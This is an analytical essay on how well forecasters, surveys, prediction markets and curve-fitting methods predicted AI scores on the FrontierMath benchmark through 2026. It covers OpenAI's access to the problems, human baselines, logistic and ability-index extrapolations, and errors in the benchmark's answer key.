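*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on the harder tiers in Epoch AI's test. Oddly, OpenAI's scores for Tier 3 and for the whole set were almost the same. This could be because longer reasoning helps most on hard problems, or because the model had seen the problems before.

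### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had seen the FrontierMath problems before its models were tested on them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has the solutions to all but a held-out set of about 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

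The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the launch in November 2024 and received it ahead of the o3 announcement in December, but at first it did not say who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know these details. Epoch AI admitted that the contract had not stopped it from telling them that an AI company was paying.

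The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. On LessWrong, a reader of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. In the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another reader worried that the problems could help OpenAI even if it never trained on them. For example, the company might use them to check a model that grades each step of an argument, and then use that grader to train another model. An OpenAI researcher publicly denied that the company had used the problems in any way to guide o3's development. Nobody could test this denial at the time because Epoch AI was still preparing the held-out set.

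Later models solved a larger share of the held-out problems, which OpenAI could not see, than of the others. Epoch AI found that, over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out private problems in Tier 4 (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the held-out problems and 18% of the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported no evidence of over-fitting, meaning no sign that the model was tuned to the problems OpenAI had seen.

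This is only partly reassuring. The score was 32 points higher on the held-out problems, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. That is more than chance usually produces, so the held-out problems are probably easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen.

Tiers 1–3 have more problems, and the difference there goes the other way. Epoch AI found in 2026 that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the problems with held-out solutions and 52% of the rest. The standard error of that difference is between 7 and 8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the true difference could also be larger. The results rule out wholesale memorisation, which would have pushed the score on the problems without held-out solutions close to 100%, but they are still consistent with an advantage of 10 points on those problems.

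The better evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in Epoch AI's test, within three points of the record at the end of 2025. Epoch AI could not have given Google the private problems without OpenAI's permission, so OpenAI's access is unlikely to explain most of the rise that forecasters were trying to predict.

### What people score

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Epoch AI held a team competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with about 40 participants, who could search the internet and write programs but could not use generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems, and o4-mini solved 22%. Seven of the problems were general enough for a strong undergraduate to attempt, and the other 16 required specialist knowledge of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory.

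None of the eight teams had an expert in all four of those fields, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team would score. The 35% of problems solved by at least one team overstates it, because it allows eight attempts at each problem. Epoch AI estimated human performance in the competition at about 20–30%, between the two figures.

The competition problems were also harder than the full benchmark, with 70% of them in Tier 3. Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. From this it estimated a human baseline of 30–50%. But the same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37%, while it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suspected that the competition's easier problems were unusually easy for their tiers. If the reweighting inflates human scores by the same proportion,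 the baseline falls to roughly 15–27%.

Epoch AI thought models would unambiguously pass the human baseline by the end of 2025. The year's best score, 40.7%, is in the middle of Epoch AI's 30–50% estimate of that baseline, so the forecast was not clearly right by that estimate. By the lower estimate, GPT-5 had already passed the baseline. Both estimates depend on the teams' limit of four and a half hours. People would probably gain more from extra time than o4-mini would, which took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

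### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest ran its survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the organisers promoted it on X, in their newsletter and among people they knew. After filtering, they had 421 respondents, of whom 353 answered the FrontierMath question.

The forecasters were far from a random sample of AI researchers. In its review of the results, Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People who already expected rapid progress were less likely to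 repeat the low forecasts of 2021.

The survey asked about five benchmarks. Respondents saw the best score so far for each, and the organisers updated some of these scores after the o3 announcement.

| Benchmark | Best score shown | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
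| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

A RE-Bench score of 1 matches a strong reference solution written by an expert, and is not a percentage. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were too low by 20 and 13 points, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Errors in both directions are an improvement, even though the five benchmarks tend to rise together, because nearly all the errors on MATH and Olympiad gold had been in the same direction.

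Respondents' reasons help explain the errors. On Cybench, many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. The record score they had seen was also outdated, because a US government institute had already measured 45% without the organisers knowing. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to rise quickly through the steep middle of an S-shaped curve and reach about 90%, but scores did not get that high.

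People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The later group scored slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to conclude from the roughly accurate benchmark forecasts that human-level machines are on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. People with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks measure only a small part of what human-level machines would need to do.

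### Before and after o3

The median of 40% combines forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement, which were very different. The median of the earlier forecasts for FrontierMath was roughly 11%, about 30 points below the eventual result. The median of the later forecasts was roughly 51%, about 10 points above the result. o3 had already beaten the earlier median before 2025 began.

Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before o3 and 275 after. If the FrontierMath answers split the same way, and nearly all the early ones were below 40%, the early answers would be the lowest third and the overall median would fall at about the 25th percentile of the later answers. So 40% was far above the typical early forecast and well below the typical later one. How close the median came to 40.7% depended on how many people happened to answer before 20 December.

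If the survey had closed just before the announcement, its median forecast would have been about 30 points too low. That is not much better than the 38-point miss on MATH in 2022, even though respondents expected AI to advance quickly. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, submitted her answers on 13 December, before the announcement, and her FrontierMath forecast was also too low. In her review for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every other benchmark.

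Answering late was an advantage on the leaderboard as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 41st overall and eighth among those who answered before o3. The 40 people ahead of him therefore included seven who answered early (5% of the early group) and 33 who answered late (12% of the late group).

The later FrontierMath forecasts deserve a little credit. Their median was off by 10 percentage points, whereas assuming the score would stay at 24% would have given an error of 17 points. But a guess of 50%, made with no knowledge of mathematics or AI, would have done about as well as the median.

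Part of the later group's error came from the starting score they had seen. That score, 24%, was the organisers' estimate, based on OpenAI's test, of what o3 could do without costing more than a human mathematician. On Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, o3 never scored above 18.7%. The later group expected a rise of about 27 points from 24%, and the actual rise from Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 22 points. They therefore judged the pace of progress better than the final score. On OpenAI's figures, though, the rise from o3 to GPT-5.2 was only about 15 points.

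The respondents also judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Of the 132 valid 80% intervals for FrontierMath, 76.5% contained the result. This is close to the ideal 80%, but all the intervals were checked against the same result, so one more strong model in December could have changed the figure a great deal.

The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had made a bolder forecast of more than 50%, and thought in hindsight that even 75% would have been reasonable. At launch, about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of both might score about 75%. But the February 2025 version had a larger share of research-level problems, which lowers that estimate to 60%. The analyst also blamed overreacting to o3 and assuming that models would master one tier before the next. Models can solve some research-level problems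 by informed guessing while failing easier ones.

### The matching markets

Manifold ran markets on the same question, which were to be decided by AI Digest's figure. The first soon became useless because traders gave its top range, 30–100%, an 89% probability. A replacement split the higher scores into narrower ranges. The February prices in the table come from a version with cash prizes and only 14 traders, and the October prices come from a play-money version with 113.

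| Best score in 2025 | February 2025 | Late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

In February, shortly after OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, traders considered a score above 65% the most likely outcome. By October, when the best single run in Epoch AI's records was 29%, they expected the year to end with a score below 35%. The survey's result of 40.7% falls in the 40–45% range, which traders gave a 12% chance in February and a 9% chance in October. Those forecasts have logarithmic scores of 2.12 and 2.41, where lower is better. Giving all six ranges equal probability would have scored 1.79, better than either forecast. The October forecast was worse than February's despite eight more months of information.

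Some of the confusion was about which scores would count. One trader on Manifold argued that the market should accept OpenAI's 32% because it was a real result from a stronger system. Another replied that it was meaningless to compare a score from a different set-up with Epoch AI's figures. The first market had already resolved to the 30–100% range based on OpenAI's score, before AI Digest confirmed that the score would count. In October, traders who accepted OpenAI's score had a much higher starting point for their forecasts than those who relied on Epoch AI's tests of public models.

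The forecasts on Metaculus moved even further. An early estimate on the site's page for the survey questions was 14%, from five forecasters. In early 2025 the median was 65.7%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%, so even the bottom of that range was more than 10 points above the actual result. The last estimate was 42.4%, from 22 forecasters.

On Metaculus and Manifold, people can replace an old forecast when news arrives, but the survey kept answers given before o3. These lowered its median from about 51% to 40%, which made it more accurate only because the later forecasts were too high. If the best score had kept rising as fast as it did in December 2024, the same answers would have made the survey's forecast too low.

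## Extrapolating FrontierMath to saturation

At the end of 2025, the best score on Tiers 1–3 was 40.7%, and forecasters had more than a year of results to extrapolate from. Using the same simple curve, they would have predicted a score of 90% anywhere from autumn 2026 to spring 2029, depending on which results they chose. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems of v2, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

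Forecasters could also use two less direct methods, counting the problems that any model had ever solved or forecasting a general measure of ability and converting it into a FrontierMath score. The ability forecasts were accurate, but the scores people derived from them were too low, probably in large part because many of the original problems contained errors.

### Drawing a curve through two scores

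Analysts often describe the S-shaped rise of benchmark scores with a logistic curve. Its formula is

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where S is the score at time t, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling, and k determines how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives

ln(S/(L − S)) = k(t − t₀).

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which compares the share of the ceiling that models have reached with the share that is left. On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise by the same amount every year, so once the forecaster has chosen a ceiling, two scores determine the whole curve.

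Suppose the ceiling is 100% and the two scores are 24% in December 2024 (the figure AI Digest used for o3) and 40.7% in December 2025. The log-odds rise from ln(24/76) ≈ −1.15 to ln(40.7/59.3) ≈ −0.38, an increase of about 0.78 in a year. A score of 90% has log-odds of ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20, which is 2.20 + 0.38 = 2.58 higher. At the same rate, that increase takes 2.58/0.78 ≈ 3.3 years, so the curve reaches 90% in spring 2029.

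If the first score is instead the 2% from FrontierMath's launch in November 2024, the starting log-odds are ln(2/98) ≈ −3.89. The log-odds then rose by 3.52 in 13 months, or 0.27 a month. At that rate, the remaining rise of 2.58 to reach 90% takes nine and a half months, until autumn 2026.

With a ceiling of 60%, the curve never reaches 90%, so the natural target is nine-tenths of the ceiling, or 54%. Starting from 24% again, the log-odds rise from ln(24/36) ≈ −0.41 to ln(40.7/19.3) ≈ 0.75, a rate of 1.15 a year, and the curve reaches 54% in early 2027. The table includes the fourth combination and each curve's value for June 2026.

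| First score | Ceiling | Date of nine-tenths of the ceiling | Score in June 2026 | Share of the ceiling in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24%, December 2024 | 100% | Spring 2029 | 50% | 50% |
| 2%, November 2024 | 100% | Autumn 2026 | 78% | 78% |
| 24%, December 2024 | 60% | Early 2027 | 47% | 79% |
| 2%, November 2024 | 60% | May 2026 | 56% | 93% |

The first two curves start a month apart and end at the same score, but their projected saturation dates differ by two and a half years. Neither starting score is ideal. The first curve starts with OpenAI's test of o3 but ends with Epoch AI's year-end result. The second curve's starting score of 2% predates Epoch AI's tests of the stronger reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the curve treats the jump they brought as part of a steady trend.

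The 40.7% score is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 3 points. If the score had been 3 points lower, the first curve would reach 90% in early 2030, and if it had been 3 points higher, in September 2028.

Using more scores from a single tester makes the estimated date much more stable. Epoch AI lists 9% for o1 in December 2024, 11% for o3-mini, 19% for o4-mini in April 2025 and 27% for GPT-5 in August. The launch score, Gemini 3 Pro's 38% and the year-end record bring the total to seven. With a ceiling of 100%, a least-squares line through the log-odds of the seven scores reaches 90% in November 2026. Leaving out the launch score, the most influential point, moves that date to March 2027. For June 2026 the two lines give 75% and 65%, both below the 87% that Claude Fable 5 scored on the corrected problems.

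### The unknown ceiling

Nobody knew FrontierMath's ceiling at the end of 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A perfect solver might therefore have scored only about 67% on v1. The ceiling was probably not much lower than 57%, because models had collectively matched the reference answers to 57% of the problems.

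Forecasters can't determine a benchmark's ceiling from early scores. When the score S is much smaller than the ceiling L, the log-odds are roughly ln S − ln L, so changing the ceiling shifts the whole line up or down, and a different t₀ cancels the shift. Curves with ceilings of 60% and 100% therefore look almost the same while scores are below 10%. They separate only later, when the forecaster needs to know which one is right.

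In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected FrontierMath scores with a logistic curve. For each benchmark, Epoch AI kept only models that had plausibly held the record when they came out. It rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1, then fitted the curve using dates alone, without data on computing power or training data. It also drew 90% prediction bands but warned that the real uncertainty was larger.

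Epoch AI projected that models would reach 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored well above that in June on the corrected problems. The forecast's timing was therefore about right, but only because Epoch AI repaired the benchmark before the deadline. A score of 70% may have been impossible on the uncorrected problems, which were the ones the projection covered.

Epoch AI expected wrong reference answers to make little difference to the fit, because most of the scores were well below any likely ceiling. That is true of the fit to past scores, but the ceiling matters for the top of the curve. In the worked example, changing it from 100% to 60% moves the date of near-saturation by two years.

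The report also said that the method works only where scores have already started to rise. Proving a substantial new theorem without human help was one of its examples of a task without such a trend. A curve fitted to FrontierMath scores does not predict when AI will be able to do that.

### Problems solved at least once

A score of 29% could mean that a model always solves the same 29% of problems, or that it can solve twice as many but each only about half the time. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to find out which was closer to the truth. Earlier research on other benchmarks had found that the share of problems solved at least once grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. If FrontierMath had followed the same pattern, each doubling of attempts would have added the same number of percentage points, and existing models could have solved every problem given enough attempts.

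GPT-5 did not follow that rule. Its gain shrank by about one point with each doubling, from 5.4 points for the first to 1.5 for the fifth. At that rate, the sixth would have added about half a point and later ones nothing. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would level off below 50% however many attempts it was given.

ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved 27% of the problems in one attempt and 49% in at least one of 16 attempts. Under the same extrapolation, more attempts would add about 6 percentage points. It also solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch AI thought this was probably because of web search, since some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure published result.

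Otherwise, the models mostly solved and missed the same problems. Epoch AI had sorted its runs into six groups, such as the 32 runs of GPT-5 or the 20 of o4-mini. Of the 165 problems solved at least once, 140 were solved in two or more groups, and the GPT-5 runs added only one problem to the total. Pooling different models therefore helped less than one might expect.

Epoch AI's estimate of 70% starts from the 57% of problems already solved. It added 7 points for unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, assuming that the two would solve none of the same new problems, which gave 64%. It had no good estimate for all the other models together, so it assumed that they could gain as much as ChatGPT Agent, which brought the total to 70%. The assumption of no overlap pushes the estimate up, but the last step is a guess.

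Repeated attempts also can't distinguish a problem that a model can't solve from one that it solves very rarely. Epoch AI gave an example in which a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰, about one time in a thousand, and needs roughly 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI retried ten problems 100 times each without success. If all ten had been of this kind, the chance of seeing no successes would still have been about 38%.

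In the same example, a successor that gets each step right nine times in ten solves the problem with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. It would succeed about every third time on a problem that had seemed out of reach after more than a hundred attempts. Real solutions don't consist of ten equally hard and independent steps, but small gains in reliability do multiply over a long argument.

Errors in the benchmark probably explain many of the other failures as of October 2025. Suppose that a third of the 290 private problems had no correct reference answer, and that models never matched a wrong one. About 193 sound problems would remain, of which models had solved 165, or 85%, at least once. The true percentage solved is uncertain because some problems were probably flagged as flawed by mistake.

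### How an estimate became a wall

Epoch AI's estimate was about the models of October 2025. The same article called the projection of 70% in the first half of 2026 believable, because models that became reliable on the problems already solved at least once would get most of the way to 70%. Epoch AI proposed checking later how much of any gain came from better reliability on those problems and how much came from solving problems that no model had solved before, which would mean a real advance in what models could do.

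Epoch AI estimated what would happen if people kept running a particular collection of models without improving them, and made no claim about architectures. Some readers took the estimate as a limit on future models. In early 2026, automated traders on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* bet against a score above 85%, explaining in comments that Epoch AI's analysis suggested a "fundamental wall" around 70% for current architectures.

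Two traders also gave the best score as 29% in their comments, although the record had been above 40% since December. One of them put the probability of success at about 20%. The market probability was 35% in April 2026, two months before Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems.

Traders had been more optimistic the previous summer, on a slightly easier question. In July 2025, when the best score in Epoch AI's tests was about 19%, traders on another Manifold market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, considered 2026 the most likely year, at 41%. They gave 2025 another 16%, which put the chance of a model reaching 80% by the end of 2026 at about 57%.

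The one good argument for betting against 85% was the benchmark's error rate. A human trader pointed out that if 5% of the reference answers were wrong, a model would need to solve about 90% of the rest to pass 85%. If a third were wrong, no model could pass 85% on v1 except by matching wrong answers. The market's rules cover only the original benchmark, not later additions, and don't specify whether a corrected version of the original counts. Someone who bet against 85% because they expected progress to stall could therefore win because of wrong reference answers instead.

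### One number for ability

The third method avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by combining many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one ability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it, which resembles the statistics that examination boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

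σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The predicted score is 50% when the model's ability, C_m, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D_b. The slope α_b depends on how much the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. The score rises faster with ability when the problems are about equally hard than when they range from easy to very hard.

A computer program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten points to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

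The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. It also produces a long series of ability scores, since new benchmarks replace saturated ones. If ability rises linearly by *g* points a year, then under the formula the score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve in time with k = α_b × *g*. The first and third methods therefore assume the same shape, but the third estimates the pace from many benchmarks.

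A single capability score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong. Epoch AI cautions that the 90% bands around its conversion curves cover the average score at a given ability, so individual models can fall outside them. In its data, GPT-5 mini scored 19% on FrontierMath with an ECI of 142, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% with an ECI of 146.

### Testing a forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra used the index for her 2026 predictions. Gemini 3 Pro then had the top ECI, 154, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what another year at that pace would give. She calculated that an ECI of 169 corresponded to about 85% on Tiers 1–3, but guessed the actual score would be nearer 80% because she expected progress to slow near saturation.

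Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in September 2026. A straight line that starts at 154 in November 2025 and rises 15.5 points a year reaches nearly 167 by September 2026. The forecast of ability was therefore on track with more than three months left.

Ho and colleagues also forecast models' ability well in 2025. They estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on the researchers' scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16). At that rate, GPT-5's ECI score of 150 in August 2025 implies a best score of about 164 in September 2026, two points below the actual result.

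The conversion from ECI to a FrontierMath score was much less accurate. GPT-5 had an ECI of about 150 and scored 27%, and Cotra's conversion maps an ECI of 169 to 85%. The logistic curve through those two points has a difficulty of about 157 and a slope of 0.14. It gives 79% for GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 166, and 69% for Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI of 162. But Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, higher than Cotra had expected from a much more capable model, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which is supposed to be harder.

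The errors in v1 can account for much of the difference. If a third of the reference answers were unusable, GPT-5's score of 27% corresponds to about 40% on the sound problems. This correction lowers the benchmark's difficulty from 157 to 152 and raises the predicted scores to 81% for Claude Fable 5 and 87% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra is also better at mathematics than its general score of 166 suggests. It scores 170 on Math-ECI, which Epoch AI calculates from mathematics benchmarks, and 164 on the equivalent index for software engineering. Using its Math-ECI instead of its general score raises its predicted score to 92%, or about 38 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4. It solved 40. The agreement is partly circular, because the model's FrontierMath results probably helped to determine its Math-ECI. A forecaster in January also could not have known either correction.

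Ho and colleagues had identified another reason for low predictions. When a benchmark is new, nearly all the models tested on it score close to zero, where the curve is flat. The data then contain little information about where it steepens, so the fit probably makes the benchmark look harder than it is. Scores predicted from a forecast of ability are therefore likely to be somewhat too low on very hard new tests.

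### How the methods did on past data

A single year is a weak test of a forecasting method. Researchers can get more evidence from backtests, in which they fit a method to earlier results and measure how far its predictions miss the later ones. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods using 38 models and six benchmarks, including the hardest part of MATH. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it only to the earlier groups.

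Two of the methods predicted a model's score directly from its training computation or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used that to predict the score. One measure was the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The other was the first principal component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models in percentage points.

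| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using a measure of ability as an intermediate step reduced the error of forecasts from the release date by a quarter to a third. This supports the idea behind the ECI, but the figures are noisy because few models set records. Training computation was a worse starting point than the release date in two of the three rows.

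If ability rises by 14 ECI points a year, an error of 8 percentage points in a FrontierMath score corresponds to about two months of progress when scores are near 50%, and more than five months when they are near 90%.

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also used Elo ratings to predict that the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, by January 2026. They thought this might be too cautious because the method didn't account for the gains from letting models reason for longer. The forecast was 6 points too high, about as far off as the median forecast in the AI Digest survey.

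### Did progress speed up?

All three methods assume that the recent pace continues. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested that assumption on four measures of ability. The first was the ECI, and the second was an index built only from mathematics tests, including FrontierMath, MATH and competition problems. The third was METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do programming tasks that a model completes half the time. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

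Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted the six months of results after the data it was fitted to.

The ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizon all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a single jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several steadily accelerating curves fit almost as well, so exactly how growth would continue remained uncertain.

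WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that companies had not trained for such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. The acceleration may have been weaker in other subjects.

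Epoch AI found that the top ECI had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. In its data, the best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in each period.

FrontierMath scores seemed to accelerate sharply in the first half of 2026, but a steady rise in ability explains much of this. At 14 ECI points a year and a slope of 0.14, a score of 40.7% rises to about 65% in six months, because it is on the steepest part of the curve. Corrections to the problems probably account for most of the remaining rise to 87%. Someone who looked only at FrontierMath could easily have inferred a sudden change in AI research that other benchmarks did not show.

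### How long benchmarks last

A much simpler forecast uses the typical lifespan of a benchmark instead of a curve. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. At FrontierMath's release, this range implied saturation between November 2025 and November 2027. Tiers 1–3 reached 87% after 19 months. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in the summer of 2025, and little more than a year later OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated it.

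This rule would have been more useful in November 2024 than any curve, since there was only one score to fit. But it is not very reliable, because tests are most likely to saturate quickly when companies care about them and models are already improving on them. Humanity's Last Exam was still far from saturated 20 months after its release. The rule also gives a wide range of dates. At the end of 2025 it still gave a range of almost two years for reaching 90% on FrontierMath, while curves fitted to the seven scores from one tester put the date within a few months of the end of 2026.

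## Tier 4 in 2026: market forecasts, corrected errors and saturation

In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 4% probability that the best Tier 4 score would reach 90% or more by the end of the year. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of Tier 4's 50 problems, and models began to earn points for correct answers that didn't match the old answer key. The corrections explain between half and all of the forecasting error, depending on how one counts.

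### Forecasts for the end of the year

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, with help from the AI Futures Project. The mathematics question now covered the best score on Tier 4 instead of Tiers 1–3. The survey closed on Sunday 25 January. One day earlier, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that the record had jumped from 19% to 31%. People who answered early therefore started from a much lower score than people who answered on the last weekend, much as o3 had divided respondents a year before.

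Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* used the survey question and stayed open after the survey, so its prices show how expectations changed. It had 24 traders in February and 33 in May.

| Best Tier 4 score in 2026 | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 30–40% | 4% | 3% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
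| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

In both February and May, traders put just over 70% on a score between 50% and 80%. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median forecast was 64% in February and 68% in May. The record in February was 31%, so the median forecast that month was for it to double within the year.

Between the two snapshots, GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 38%. One trader on Manifold called the new model's scores insane, and another replied that they had probably overreacted. A third pointed out that models had now collectively solved 42% of the problems, although the market's rules don't allow pooled results. Traders moved probability from the ranges below 60% to those between 60% and 90%, but left the top range unchanged.

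Traders in a separate Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, were more optimistic about the easier tiers. In April, they gave an 86% chance that a model would reach 80% on Tiers 1–3 during the year. The same score on Tier 4 was not among the market's 20 most likely outcomes, all priced at 67% or higher.

### Scores on the old and corrected problems

When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The scores in the table up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's tests, and the later ones come from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

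| Date | Model | Version | Tier 4 | Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | 13% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 19% | 38% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | 31% | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 38% | 50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | v1 | 35% | – |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | v2 | 73% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 88% | 87% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | v2 | 73.2% | – |
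| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | v2 | 83.0% | – |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | v2 | 87.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | 97.6% | – |

The v1 scores already differ somewhat in method. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out, but it retested only some of them. Gemini 3 Pro's 19% counts three problems as wrong because of technical failures, and it would have scored 25% if it had solved all three. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its usual software kept timing out.

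Until March, the total number of problems solved by at least one model was a good predictor of the next record. That total was nine when Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro then solved nine on its own. The total had reached 13 by January, when Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 Pro could solve 15. That run raised the total to 17, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in March. A forecaster could have used this pattern to predict the next record, but little beyond it. The March total of 20 implied a next record of about 42%.

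Three months later the highest score was twice that, on a test with the same name.

### The audit

When the benchmark launched, Epoch AI's second reviews of a random sample suggested that about one problem in 20 had an error. In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired two problems in Tier 4. In the first, the marking program had rejected correct answers, and five versions of OpenAI's models gained a point when Epoch AI re-marked their answers. In the second, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI gave the corrected statement to every model that had scored above 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the problem.

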